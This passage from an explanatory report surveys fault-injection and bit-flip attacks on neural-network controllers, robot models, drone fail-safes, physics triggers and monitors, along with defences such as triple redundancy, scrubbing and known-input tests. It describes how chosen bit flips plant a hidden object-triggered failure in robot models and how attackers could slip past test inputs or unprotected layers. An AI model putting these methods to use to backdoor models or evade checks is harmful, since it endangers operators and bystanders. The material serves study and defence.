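Slooff and colleagues tested recovery in a similar game, where the controller must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. They used software to insert wrong weights into a controller that calculates each action's value as a weighted sum of features. In one version, each weight affected only one action in one position. That version recovered from all 23 ordinary wrong values that had changed its behaviour, but from only 2 of 30 values that were infinite or "not a number", the result of calculations such as infinity minus infinity.

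A second version described each position with eight features, such as its coordinates and distance to the goal, so each weight affected many positions. It recovered from only 26 of 56 ordinary errors. Neural networks share weights in the same way, which might make their errors harder to repair. But the two versions also used different maps and learning rates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shared weights from the effects of those differences.

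The researchers also glitched a small neural network with 340 weights, which played the same game on the microcontroller, while it updated its weights. The glitches changed some weights in 29% to 35% of trials, depending on the stage of training. In the most damaging trials, all 340 weights became "not a number", which left the network with nothing useful to learn from.

Glitches during the trained network's decisions were much less effective. They caused a wrong move in 0.44% of trials when the search covered the whole computation, and in 2% to 3% when it concentrated on shorter periods. The weights stayed intact, so the network could choose correctly again at the next step. All these percentages come from searches for effective glitches, so they don't measure how often an attacker who had finished searching would succeed.

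The traffic controller's decisions were even harder to manipulate. Slooff and colleagues glitched the controller 4,520 times in each of two traffic situations and never changed the light setting. At least 99% of the attempts crashed the microcontroller. The controller chooses between only two settings, so its decision depends on one comparison, which may leave few opportunities for a glitch to change the answer without stopping the program.

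### Three copies of the table

Slooff and colleagues also tried to protect the traffic controller with triple modular redundancy (TMR). They kept three copies of the table, chose the light setting by majority vote and compared the copies after every update.

They then glitched 200 updates. The copies disagreed in 72 cases, and the vote restored the correct table every time. In the other 128, the microcontroller halted. TMR therefore prevented lasting corruption in this test, but an attacker could still shut down the traffic lights by causing a halt, which is easier to notice than a corrupted table.

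The protected update took about 1,800 to 1,970 clock cycles instead of 777. That extra time hardly matters when the controller makes a decision every five seconds, but it could matter in a machine that needs a new output every few microseconds.

Slooff and colleagues glitched only the updates. They did not attack the vote or try to corrupt several copies at once. All three copies received the same reward, so if a glitch corrupted it before the controller used it, every copy would learn the same wrong value and the vote would not detect the error. The researchers did not measure the effect on traffic with TMR in place, because they had to restore the table after each crash.

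As in Ordoñez and Yang's attack on the DPU, the attacker also had help with timing, because the microcontroller sent a signal when the targeted calculation began.

### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, are much larger networks than the controllers above. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested models with about 3 to 7 billion weights stored as 8-bit integers. At that size, 7 billion weights take up 7 gigabytes, so an FPGA would have to keep them in external memory. The researchers ran their simulations on a graphics processor and emulated every bit flip in software.

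Researchers chose which bits to flip with a gradient-based search like the one used against image classifiers, but targeted a robot's movements. They then let the damaged models control simulated robot arms. The number of flips needed to make the robot fail depended strongly on how the model produced its output.

| How the model produces a movement | Model | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates the numbers directly | OpenVLA-OFT | 1 |
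| Chooses each number from 256 possible values | OpenVLA | 1 to 5 |
| Starts with random numbers and refines them in steps | π0 and π0.5 | About 100 to 300 |

With three well-chosen bit flips, OpenVLA failed all 50 attempts at one set of tasks, compared with a success rate of 88% without flips. With 300 random flips, it still succeeded 80% of the time. OpenVLA picks the highest-scoring value for each part of a movement, much as a classifier picks a label. This helps against small errors, but a well-chosen flip in an early layer can change many of these choices at once.

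Gao and colleagues argue that small errors in OpenVLA's movements build up over a task of about 200 steps. The set with the longest tasks needed only one flip, which fits this explanation, but the undamaged model already failed half of those tasks. The errors were also larger than the argument suggests. After three flips, the average change in a movement was 0.105, compared with a typical movement size of 0.169. Errors that large might make a robot fail even if they didn't build up much.

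The models that use flow matching, which refines movements in steps, needed many more flips. The refinement may reduce some of the damage, but the researchers could not establish this as the cause. The number of flips also depends on how well the search picks them. With an earlier scoring method, it took about 1,000 flips to make π0 fail completely, and with an improved version it took about 100. A better search might need even fewer, so these figures don't establish a safety limit.

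Gao and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real six-jointed robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl. The intact model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. It succeeded in 16 with 100 random bit flips, but in none with 100 chosen ones. The drop to zero is too large to be chance, though the difference between 14 and 16 could be.

The researchers used a real robot but emulated the faults by changing the weights in software, so the test does not show that an attacker could deliver 100 exact flips through hardware. The comparison with random flips also doesn't show how much the search contributed beyond picking a layer and a bit position. The chosen flips were almost all in the final output layer and almost all changed the top bit of a weight, while the random ones were spread across the model and could hit any bit. Random flips of top bits in the output layer might have done more damage than random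 flips across the whole model.

A robot that fails to put a block in a bowl doesn't necessarily make a dangerous movement. In tests on recorded inputs, three bit flips reversed OpenVLA's command to open or close the gripper in 99% of steps but hardly changed its commands for moving the arm. A robot with that fault could drop whatever it was holding. With 30 flips, 60% of the commands fell outside the normal range and 41% reversed direction. But the robot did not carry out any of these commands, so the tests did not measure the effects of feedback or of any limits in the motor controller.

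### Protecting a few per cent of the weights

The most damaging flips were concentrated in a few layers, so Gao and colleagues tested whether protecting those layers would be enough. They searched again for the best attack, this time excluding the protected weights. This is stricter than repeating the old attack because the attacker can adapt. Without an attack, the robot succeeded in 90% of the simulated tasks.

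| Protected part | Share of weights | Success after 3 flips | After 10 flips | After 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |
| One early layer | 3.1% | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Randomly chosen weights | 3.0% | 10% | Not reported | Not reported |

Protecting a single layer let the robot finish most tasks even after 100 bit flips. This worked better than excluding individual bits in VGG-16, as Yao and colleagues did, because protecting a whole layer leaves no similar bits nearby for the attacker to use instead.

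Another test measured only the change in the robot's movements. Protecting the output layer alone did not change the number of bit flips needed, because an attacker could still succeed with three flips in the early layer. Protecting both layers, which hold 5.3% of the weights, raised that number to 100. This test seems to have used OpenVLA-OFT, while the success rates in the table appear to come from OpenVLA, so the two results are not for the same robot.

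Selective protection also failed on π0. Gao and colleagues protected 14% of the weights in the part that generates its movements, but the attack still worked through other weights. A designer would have to test each model, and some models may need all their weights protected.

The researchers assumed the protection would work perfectly and did not build it. They estimate that adding one check byte to every eight bytes of a 7-billion-weight model would take about 0.9 gigabytes of extra memory. Protecting only 3% to 5% of the weights would need far less, but would leave most of the model open to an attack that nobody has tried yet.

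### Failures that wait for an object

An attacker may want a robot to work normally until a certain object appears. Gao and colleagues tried to create such a hidden trigger with bit flips, but the robot then also failed when the object was absent.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had more success in *FlipVLA*, where they used 68 emulated bit flips to make simulated robots fail when they saw a certain object, such as a red mug. Sixty flips turned part of the network into a detector for the object, and the other eight made that detector disrupt the robots' movements. Across two models and four sets of tasks, the attack worked 90% to 100% of the time, while the robots' success rate without the object fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Ordinary tests would probably miss such a fault, since testers would have no reason to include the object.

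### When the controller stops or crashes

The consequences of a fault also depend on what the machine does when its controller fails. Podivinsky, Lojda and Kotasek (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant FPGA-based Robot Controller*, studied this on a real FPGA at Brno University of Technology. Their controller guided a simulated robot through a maze using a path-finding algorithm rather than a neural network.

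The researchers emulated radiation faults by reading the FPGA's configuration memory, flipping a bit and writing the data back. They injected faults into three parts of the controller, with and without TMR, and ran each test 1,000 times. In one set of tests, they flipped a single bit before the robot started. In the other, they flipped a new bit every five seconds until the controller failed or the robot reached its goal.

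| Part with flipped bits | Failures with one flip | The same with TMR | Failures with repeated flips | The same with TMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation of position | 29 | 0 | 344 | 23 |
| Detection of obstacles | 187 | 4 | 639 | 83 |
| Motor control | 48 | 10 | 774 | 378 |

A single bit flip in obstacle detection caused a failure in almost a fifth of the runs, and triple modular redundancy (TMR) prevented nearly all of these. Podivinsky and colleagues believe that the remaining failures occurred when a flip hit the voter that compares the three copies. TMR helped less against repeated flips, especially in motor control. Nothing repaired the damaged copies, so faults could accumulate until the majority was wrong.

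Most failures made the robot stop rather than crash. Without TMR, random single flips caused 264 failures in the 3,000 runs, six of which ended in a collision with a wall. Repeated flips caused 1,757 failures and 15 collisions.

The result covers only bit flips in look-up tables. Buccellato and colleagues found that, on the DPU, flips in the wiring were more likely to cause serious errors. A neural controller might also fail differently, because a damaged network may keep producing plausible movements, whereas a path-finding circuit can get stuck when its control logic breaks.

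Stopping is also safer for some machines than for others. A small robot can stand still in a maze without much risk, but a drone whose motors stop will fall. Drones therefore have fail-safe software that takes over in an emergency, but attackers can target that software too.

Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Glitch in the Sky*, attacked the fail-safe code of PX4, a widely used drone autopilot. They applied physical voltage glitches to a microcontroller of a type common in flight controllers. The experiment involved no FPGA or neural network. The microcontroller ran only the relevant part of the software, on a board not connected to a drone.

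PX4 has to respond when the drone loses its radio signal or its battery runs low. Depending on the problem and the settings, it may fly the drone home or land it immediately. The glitches sometimes reset the microcontroller, but they could also change the response it selected. In the most common successful attacks, the software took no action.

Hsiao and colleagues then emulated the glitch in a flight simulator by setting the response to "none". When the radio signal was lost or the battery was low, the simulated drone hovered instead of flying home. When the battery was almost empty, it still landed, apparently because another part of the autopilot gave landing a higher priority.

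In the simulation, the drone failed to return, but it did not crash or obey an attacker. A drone that hovers until its battery is almost empty may land in the wrong place, where a thief could take it. Landing could also be dangerous if the drone is over water or a busy road.

The proposed attack needs a small glitching circuit inside the flight controller, which someone could add before the controller reaches the customer. The experiment again relied on a start signal from the microcontroller, and Hsiao and colleagues did not build a hidden circuit that could work without one.

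The same problem could arise when a single chip contains both the FPGA that runs the neural network and the processor that runs the fail-safe code. Gross and colleagues showed that FPGA circuits that draw a lot of power can cause faults in such a processor. A voltage disturbance might therefore affect both the network and the software that should take over from it.

### Glitching an FPGA while it steers

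There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers physically glitched an FPGA while it ran a neural network that steered a machine, though one may exist. Each experiment on control covers only part of that situation.

| Experiment | Hardware | Faults | Controller | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | None, software only | Emulated | Table and neural networks | Simulated grid and drone |
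| Slooff and colleagues | Microcontroller | Physical | Table for traffic lights, neural network for a game | Simulated junction and game |
| Gao and colleagues | Graphics processor for the simulations | Emulated | Neural networks | Simulated and real robot arms |
| Zhao and colleagues | None, software only | Emulated | Neural networks | Simulated robot arms |
| Podivinsky and colleagues | FPGA | Emulated | Path-finding circuit | Simulated robot |
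| Hsiao and colleagues | Microcontroller | Physical on the board, emulated in flight | Fail-safe software | Simulated drone |

Ordoñez and Yang pushed an FPGA classifier towards a chosen group of labels by glitching its last layer. In a controller, the last layer produces the movement, so an attacker might use a similar glitch to push the machine in a certain direction. But each glitch would spoil only one output, and a stable machine might recover at the next step.

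The attacker would have to repeat the glitch to keep the machine off course. A DPU running a network the size of ResNet50 can produce over 100 outputs per second, and each would need its own well-timed glitch. A circuit hidden on the board could produce glitches at that rate, since the DPU repeats the same schedule for every input. But the repeated disturbances would give a voltage sensor many chances to detect the attack.

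A glitch that leaves a persistent fault would avoid this problem. Chaudhuri and colleagues corrupted a multiply-accumulate unit while the FPGA was loading it, and the unit kept producing wrong totals after the attack ended. In a controller, one such fault could distort every later movement. But the attacker could not choose which bits changed, so the machine might veer off course, stop or behave normally.

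## What happens when the network is the monitor?

Some networks monitor a machine instead of controlling it. They take in vibrations, temperatures or messages and classify them as normal or abnormal. A wrong classification doesn't change what the machine does, so the machine's behaviour won't show that the monitor has failed.

A monitor can fail in two ways, by missing a problem or by raising a false alarm.

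### Missed events and false alarms

Suppose a monitor on a pump checks 100 inputs a second, or 6,000 a minute. A fault that raises its false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points adds six alarms a minute, or 8,640 a day, and operators would soon start to ignore them. On a test set, the same fault might lower accuracy from 99.9% to 99.8%, a drop few people would worry about.

Even a fault-free monitor can raise many false alarms. In *A Lightweight Multi-Attack CAN Intrusion Detection System on Hybrid FPGAs*, Khandelwal and Shreejith (2024) used AMD's DPU to detect attacks on the Controller Area Network, which connects a vehicle's electronic units and has no built-in way to authenticate messages. Their detector was over 99% accurate and had a false-alarm rate of 0.07%. At 100 normal messages a second, that is about four false alarms a minute. If the rate rose by 0.1 percentage points, there would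 be about ten a minute.

Khandelwal and Shreejith did not inject faults, and there seems to be no published study that measures how faults affect an FPGA network that detects vehicle intrusions or monitors a machine's condition. The configuration-memory flips that Buccellato and colleagues tested on the DPU could also affect such a detector, but their results for image labels don't show whether the detector would miss more attacks or raise more false alarms.

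Designers can filter out isolated false alarms by requiring three alarms in a row. If the monitor processes 100 inputs a second and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, three in a row occur about once in 116 days. The rule delays a real alarm by only 20 milliseconds. However, it does little against a persistent fault, and it helps an attacker who wants the monitor to miss an event, because the attacker then needs to suppress only every third alarm.

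Missed events are harder to notice. Suppose the pump has one dangerous episode a month, lasting ten seconds. A monitor stuck on "normal" would be wrong for 1,000 of the month's 259 million inputs, so 99.9996% of its reports would be correct. A working monitor on a healthy pump would produce almost the same record. One flipped bit could cause this, for example by setting a high bit in the bias of the "normal" class so that this class always scored highest.

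A transient fault matters less here because the monitor has 1,000 chances to raise an alarm during a ten-second episode, whereas some monitors have only one.

### Choosing which collisions to keep

Belle II, a particle detector in Tsukuba, Japan, records collisions between electrons and positrons. Particle bunches cross up to 254 million times a second, far too often to store all the data, so a first-level trigger running on FPGAs decides within microseconds which events to keep. Any event it misses is lost for good, and accepting too much background uses up capacity in the next stage, which can handle an average of 30,000 events a second.

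*Real-time graph neural networks on FPGAs for the Belle II electromagnetic calorimeter* (Haide, Neu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network for part of this trigger. The calorimeter measures the energy of electrons and photons with 8,736 crystals, which the trigger electronics combine into 576 cells. The network treats the active cells as points in a graph and groups them into clusters, each of which should represent one particle. It estimates each cluster's position and energy and scores how likely the cluster is to be a real signal. It processes about eight million time windows a second.

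The network has run alongside the existing trigger since late 2024, but it does not yet affect live decisions. It takes 3.168 microseconds to produce a result, and the limit for its part of the trigger is 1.221 microseconds. A fault today could corrupt the data used to evaluate the network, but would not make Belle II lose an event.

### Bit flips in the Belle II trigger

*RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues, 2026) simulates what radiation might do to a newer version of this circuit, which is faster and also produces trigger bits, the yes-or-no signals that feed into the final decision. The simulation uses the circuit's register-transfer-level (RTL) description, which specifies the registers and the signals between them before design software maps them onto the FPGA.

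The researchers injected 1,442,840 single-bit flips across 211,245 signals. Each flip lasted until the circuit next wrote to that signal. They looked for three kinds of failure: part of the circuit stopped making progress, a run took too long, or the output no longer followed the format the data-recording system expects.

Testing one fault per run would have taken about 488 days, so the experiment injected a new fault every 1.846 microseconds on average, several orders of magnitude more often than radiation would cause one. Of 5,908 runs with faults anywhere in the design, only one finished without a failure, but this is a poor guide to how often the real trigger would fail. The more useful result is that the first failure came after 44 microseconds on average, by which time the circuit had received about 24 flips.

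The researchers also tested each part separately. In one set of runs, larger parts received more faults, as they would under uniform radiation. In the other, every part received faults at the same rate. The last column below is the average time to failure divided by the time between faults.

| Part | Share of signals | Time to failure under uniform radiation | Flips before failure at equal rates |
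|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing of the cell data | 22.7% | 78 microseconds | about 16 |
| Neural network | 55.0% | 80 microseconds | about 25 |
| Selection of clusters | 2.8% | 486 microseconds | about 32 |
| Link to the data-recording system | 19.4% | 236 microseconds | about 59 |

Preprocessing has less than half as many signals as the network but failed just as quickly, because each bit flip there did more harm. Sotiropoulos and colleagues recommend protecting preprocessing and the network first. They rule out triple modular redundancy for the whole design, since three copies would not fit on one FPGA and spreading them over several would take too long.

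The link may be more fragile than it appears in the table. The researchers detected most stalls by checking whether each stage was still sending data, but all their checks came before the link. When they looked only at the final output, the link failed sooner than preprocessing or cluster selection at the same fault rate.

Checking between stages also detected failures much earlier. For faults anywhere in the design, the new checks took 44 microseconds on average, compared with 110 for the original ones. The trigger would receive about 530 time windows in those 66 microseconds. The checks could run beside the accelerator without delaying it. The researchers expect that a reset would usually clear a stall, though they did not test this.

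The effect on event selection is unknown. Sotiropoulos and colleagues fed the circuit random cell data and did not count wrong clusters or wrong trigger bits. A run could therefore pass even if the trigger would have rejected a collision it should have kept.

### What an attacker could learn from this

The flips in this study represent accidental radiation faults. Some of the findings would still help an attacker who wanted to stop the trigger, because a stalled preprocessing stage blocks the data whatever the cause. Haide and colleagues require any trigger that takes part in the live decision to run without interruption, because a failure halts the whole experiment. An attack that caused such a halt would be easy to notice.

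The times to failure don't apply to an attack, and the ranking of the parts may not either. The simulation treated every signal as equally likely to flip, whereas a voltage or clock glitch mainly affects the slowest paths. An attacker who wanted Belle II to miss certain events without anyone noticing would need to change the trigger bits while keeping the output format intact. The study did not examine this kind of attack.

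The study also left out configuration memory, where a flip would last much longer. Some FPGAs avoid that problem. *Enabling Low-Latency Machine learning on Radiation-Hard FPGAs with hls4ml* (2026) describes a network for the tunnel of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. It runs on a PolarFire FPGA, which keeps its configuration in flash memory immune to single-event upsets. Registers, control logic and on-chip data memory can still flip, so the kinds of fault simulated for Belle II could still occur.

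### A corrupted measurement

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and reading them produces noisy analogue signals that ordinary electronics must turn into zeros and ones. A neural network can do this conversion, but if it makes an error, the user receives a wrong result even though the quantum processor worked correctly.

In *Fault Attacks on ML-based Quantum Control and Error Correction*, Etim and Szefer (2025) attacked two networks of this kind with physical voltage glitches. They ran both networks on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller, not an FPGA, and did not connect it to a quantum computer. As in several earlier experiments, the microcontroller signalled when the targeted layer began.

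The first network converts the signals from five qubits into one of 32 possible answers. The most effective glitch found, aimed at the first ReLU step, produced a wrong answer in 27 of 96 attempts. The most effective glitches on the later layers produced between 4 and 7 wrong answers. The glitches may not have caused all of these errors, because the network also makes mistakes without them. For readings whose correct answer was 10010, the network was right about 74% of the time without a glitch and 63% with the most effective one. Under that glitch, it answered 00001 about 14% of the time.

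Such a bias could outlast the attack. Quantum computers use their own readings to adjust the signals that control the qubits, and Etim and Szefer argue that biased readings could therefore leave the machine badly calibrated, though they did not test this.

The second network helps correct errors in the qubits. It reads a pattern of check results and picks a correction from 26 options in one version and 51 in the other. Without glitches, both versions were right on every test case. A single glitch reduced accuracy to between 21.57% and 39.22%, depending on the version and the layer. Most of the wrong answers were the first correction on the list.

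To find out why, the researchers used software to write infinite values or "not a number" into the first layer's output. The network then chose the first correction for every input. This result matches what the glitches did but doesn't prove that they produced such values. A likely explanation for the result is that the program compares the scores one by one, like the argmax circuit that Malik and colleagues attacked. Comparisons with "not a number" are always false, so no later option replaces the first.

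The same failure would leave a monitor stuck on "normal" if that is the first class on its list. A designer could put an alarm first instead. Like the infinite values in the traffic controller, this failure may not occur in an FPGA network that uses only integers. Etim and Szefer expect early, wide layers to be vulnerable on FPGAs too, but they leave testing this to future work.

Another suggested defence is to watch for a network that picks the same correction for many different inputs. That makes sense for error correction, where the right answer keeps changing, but it would not work for the pump, where "normal" is almost always the right answer.

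### Testing a monitor with known inputs

Operators can find out whether a monitor is stuck by giving it an input with a known answer. For the pump, they could play a recording of a failing bearing between two real readings and check that the monitor raises an alarm. The test should pass through the whole system, including the step that compares the score with the alarm threshold, since a fault there can also suppress an alarm.

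A test like this can find a persistent fault only if the fault changes the output for the test input. The neuron from earlier has weights +5, −3 and +2. With inputs 1, 9 and 2, its total is 5 − 27 + 4 = −18, so it outputs zero. If the bit worth 16 flips in the first weight, +5 becomes +21 and the total becomes −2, but the output is still zero. With inputs 10, 4 and 7, the same flip would change the output from 52 to 212.

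Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs*, measured what share of a network's weights and biases functional tests reach. A test image reaches a weight or bias if a small change to that value would affect the network's output. They worked with software models, not FPGAs. In a classifier for small colour pictures, an average training image reached only 36% of the weights and biases. Twenty carefully chosen images reached 82%, but 10,000 reached only four percentage points more. Even the whole training set missed about 8%.

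The researchers therefore added artificial images designed to reach the remaining values. They then changed the network's weights or biases 10,000 times with each of two published attack methods. Twenty tests detected 87% to 89% of the changes, and 50 tests detected 96% to 97%. These attacks were not designed to evade the tests. An attacker who knew the test images could look for changes that don't alter the network's outputs for them.

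*VerIDeep* (2018) makes that harder by using inputs that look ordinary but are especially sensitive to changes in the weights. The method is for customers who want to check that a cloud provider is running the model they uploaded, but the same idea could apply to a monitor.

A test can also target the arithmetic hardware directly. Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays*, send four short test inputs through a systolic array each time it loads new weights. The first is all ones, so each column adds up its weights. A column with weights 5, −3 and 2 should give 4, or 00000100. The second uses minus ones and subtracts one more, which gives −5, or 11111011. Every bit differs from the first result, so an output bit stuck at 0 or 1 shows up in one of the two tests.

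In a simulation of a custom chip, not an FPGA, the four tests caught about 94% of permanent stuck-bit faults. They added 0.5% to 2% to the running time and 3% to the array's area. Most of the faults they missed were inside the multipliers. Peltekis and colleagues argue that if the tests find no faults, errors with the current weights are very unlikely. But the tests use only small numbers such as 1 and 4, so they could miss a multiplier fault that appears only with larger inputs.

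Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, report 100% fault coverage with a single test input. Their method is for memristive hardware, which computes inside its memory cells. Coverage also counts only the faults that researchers test, so the result doesn't show that one input would be enough on an FPGA.

Testing with known inputs is a poor way to catch transient faults. If one in every 100 inputs is a test, a brief fault at a random moment has about a 1% chance of hitting one. An attacker who can recognise the tests can avoid them. Even a persistent fault may go unnoticed for up to 20 seconds if 20 different tests run in rotation, one per second, and only one of them reveals it.

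Some persistent faults could go undetected in every test because they affect the network's response to only one kind of event. Zhao and colleagues similarly made simulated robots fail only when a chosen object was in view. If an attacker could do the same to a pump monitor, the monitor might detect every bearing failure in the test set and still miss a leaking seal.

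## What does redundancy buy, and what does it cost?

Tests with known inputs usually miss transient faults. A designer can check every result by computing it more than once and comparing the answers. This repetition uses additional logic, power or time, and it only helps if the copies don't all go wrong together.

### Two copies, three copies or a second run

In duplication, two identical circuits process the same input and a comparator checks that their outputs match. A mismatch reveals an error but not which copy made it, so the machine has to repeat the calculation, switch to a backup or stop. If each copy is independently wrong in 1% of computations, at least one is wrong in about 2%, so the pair raises an alarm about twice as often as a single circuit would fail. That may be acceptable for a robot that can safely stand still, but less so for a drone in flight.

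TMR adds a third copy and takes the majority result, so the machine can carry on after one copy fails. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p. The vote goes wrong if at least two copies are wrong. There are three possible pairs, and each pair is wrong while the third copy is right with probability p²(1 − p). All three are wrong with probability p³. Together:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.01, this is about 0.0003, so one failure in every 100 computations becomes one in about 3,400. The formula holds only if the voter is perfect and the copies fail independently. If the voter itself fails once in 1,000 computations, the total failure probability is about 0.0013, and most of the failures come from the voter.

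The third option is to run the same circuit two or three times. This needs little extra logic but takes two or three times as long. Two runs of ResNet50 on the DPU would take 17 milliseconds per image instead of 8.5. In the fusion device described earlier, a second run would increase the sensor-to-output delay from 17.6 to about 25 microseconds.

Repeating a computation catches a transient fault, since a brief disturbance normally corrupts only one of the runs. But if a fault has changed the circuit or a stored weight, every run gives the same wrong answer. An attacker who knows the schedule could also glitch both runs at the same step, though a random pause between them would make that harder.

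### Faults that the copies share

Suppose p is still 0.01, but a tenth of all faults affect all three copies in the same way. The vote can't correct these, so they cause a failure with probability 0.001. The other faults are independent, with a probability of 0.009 per copy, and add about 3 × 0.009², or 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, four times as high as before.

| Share of faults that hit all copies alike | Probability that the vote is wrong | Improvement over one copy |
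|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 | 34 times |
| 10% | 0.0012 | 8 times |
| 50% | 0.0051 | 2 times |
| 100% | 0.0100 | None |

Tests with one bit flip at a time suggest that a tenth is a realistic figure. A single flip can defeat the vote only by hitting something the copies share, such as the voter or the wiring around it. In the maze robot described earlier, up to about a fifth of such failures remained with TMR, depending on the part of the controller. *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal* (Brown, 2026) found that 2.55% of random faults in configuration memory affected an object detector built without a DPU. TMR cut that share to between a fifth and a quarter of its original value.

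The shared portion is probably much larger for glitches. A radiation particle usually strikes one copy, but copies on the same chip normally share a power supply and a clock. They process the same data in step, so a glitch reaches all of them during the same operation. If three copies of the argmax circuit from *Precision Strike* ran on one clock, for example, a single glitch would hit the same comparison in each. If all three kept the wrong class, the voter would pass it on.

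The copies may not fail identically, though. The design software routes the wires of each copy differently, so one copy has less timing slack than another, and a mild glitch might corrupt only the slowest. If the copies give three different wrong answers, a comparator can at least raise an alarm, whereas a voter that works bit by bit would combine them into a fourth answer.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often a glitch corrupts three copies of a neural network in the same way, but the way glitches work suggests which kinds of separation between the copies would help.

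| What each copy has to itself | What this should help against | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Its own region of the chip | A flip in wiring close to two copies, or an electromagnetic pulse aimed at one spot | Glitches on the shared supply or clock |
| A start a few cycles after the previous copy | One brief glitch, which hits a different operation in each copy | Long or repeated glitches |
| Its own clock source | A glitch on one clock | Glitches on the shared supply |
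| Its own chip, supply regulator and clock | A glitch on one supply or clock | Wrong inputs or weights sent to every chip, and faults in the voter |

The traffic-light experiment by Slooff and colleagues somewhat supports staggering the copies. A microcontroller handles copies one after another, which may be why the vote restored the correct table whenever the copies disagreed.

*Modelling electronic circuit failures using a Xilinx FPGA system* (Carney, McWilliam and Purvis, 2015) describes redundancy across separate chips as the most reliable arrangement and the most expensive, partly because it needs a radiation-hardened voter outside the FPGAs. Sending data between chips also adds delay that the Belle II trigger can't tolerate.

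Three copies on one chip also draw roughly three times as much current as one, which lowers the shared supply voltage further and slows the logic. A designer may have to reduce the clock speed to keep the same protection against a voltage glitch.

### What three copies cost on a real FPGA

Three copies of a circuit can take more than three times the logic of one. Carney and colleagues measured this on a Xilinx Virtex-6 FPGA with an array of multipliers rather than a neural network. A single array used 4,245 lookup tables (LUTs). Three arrays with a voter used 17,564, about 4.1 times as many. When they tripled every adder and multiplier separately and gave each its own voter, the design needed 176,555 LUTs and did not fit on the chip.

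Design software makes TMR harder to build because it removes duplicate logic to save space. The researchers had to mark the copies so that the software would keep them.

They then emulated configuration bit flips in the real FPGA, one after another, until the output changed. The single array failed after 4,957 flips on average, and the TMR version after 9,608. The results varied so much that some TMR circuits failed as early as unprotected ones.

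The 1.9-fold gain may overstate the benefit, because the researchers appear to have aimed the flips at bits that each circuit used. Under uniform radiation, a circuit with 4.1 times as much logic would collect flips about 4.1 times as fast. The protected circuit would then reach 9,608 flips in roughly half the time the single array needs to reach 4,957, so on average it would fail sooner.

The TMR formula shows how this can happen. At p = 0.1, the vote fails with probability 0.028, compared with 0.1 for a single copy. At p = 0.5, the vote is no better than a single copy, and at p = 0.6 it is worse, failing with probability 0.648. Flips in configuration memory stay until something repairs them, so without repair p keeps rising and TMR protects a circuit well only for a short time.

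### Scrubbing

Scrubbing provides that repair for configuration memory. The scrubber uses check codes or a stored reference to find changed bits, and corrects them while the circuit keeps running.

Accidental flips are usually rare enough for this to work. For the largest Virtex-6 chip, Carney and colleagues cite an average of 648 years between radiation failures at sea level. At 40,000 feet near the poles, the rate can be 560 times as high, which shortens the average to about 14 months.

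With scrubbing alone, thousands of wrong results can occur before the repair, as in the FINN circuit described earlier. TMR can keep the output correct in the meantime, since the two working copies outvote the damaged one until the repair is complete.

Suppose each copy suffers one harmful upset every 1,000 hours on average, and a repair takes a tenth of a second. After an upset in one copy, the chance that another copy is hit before the repair is

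2 × 0.1 seconds ÷ 3,600,000 seconds ≈ 0.00000006

or about one in 18 million. Without scrubbing, the second upset would arrive after another 500 hours on average. This is why designers usually combine the two methods.

Scrubbing restores only the circuit. It doesn't correct a wrong weight in block RAM or external memory, a wrong running total, or a counter that has jumped to the wrong value. It also can't undo an output the machine has already acted on or repair a permanently stuck cell. A repaired copy may need a reset, or fresh data from the other two, before it works in step with them again.

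Most glitches corrupt a calculation and leave configuration memory intact, so a scrubber has nothing to repair. Chaudhuri and colleagues caused lasting corruption in a circuit while the FPGA was loading it. A scrubber that takes its reference from the loaded circuit would preserve that damage. An intruder who can write to configuration memory, like the test program on the Kria boards, could flip bits in two copies before the scrubber repairs either, or switch the scrubber off.

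### Protecting only the sensitive layers

Tripling a whole network often takes too much hardware, so some researchers triple only the parts where faults do the most harm. In *Selective Hardening for Neural Networks in FPGAs*, Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2019) tested this on two networks, using neutron beams to cause physical faults. One network had 19 weights and identified iris species from flower measurements, and the other had 1,848 weights and recognised handwritten digits.

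The researchers first flipped configuration bits in each layer separately to see how often a flip changed the output. They called an error critical if it changed the label and tolerable if it changed only the scores. Tolerable errors were more common in both networks. The most sensitive layer was the hidden layer in the flower network and the last fully connected layer in the digit network.

They tripled those layers and put the FPGAs in the neutron beams. Each chip received more neutrons in 20 to 40 hours than it would in a million years on the ground. In the flower network, protecting the hidden layer used 45% more logic and reduced the error rate by 64%, while full TMR used about 200% more logic and reduced the error rate by 85%. Moving the voter from the FPGA to the processor on the same chip made almost no difference, which suggests that the voter was not the main cause of the remaining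 errors.

The digit network was tiny by current standards, but a full TMR version still did not fit on the chip. Tripling only the last layer used 8% more logic, and Libano and colleagues report that this masked about 40% of faults. But critical errors, which change the label, fell by only 14%, because most of the masked faults would not have changed the label anyway.

The researchers compare the designs by dividing the percentage of masked faults by the logic used, and partial protection scores best. That measure suits a satellite that has a fixed chip and can tolerate some wrong labels. For a network that steers a vehicle, the number of remaining critical errors matters more, and protecting the digit network achieved little by that measure. The paper gives no figures for extra power or delay.

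A designer can also protect individual channels or neurons instead of whole layers. In *Selective Hardening of Critical Neurons in Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2022) applied TMR in software to the neurons that contribute most to the output. This made two image classifiers more robust, but they used more memory and took slightly longer to run. The researchers did not build it on an FPGA.

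In all of these methods, designers choose what to protect by studying accidental or random faults. An attacker can target the unprotected part, as Gao and colleagues did with one of their robot models.

### A DPU for use in space

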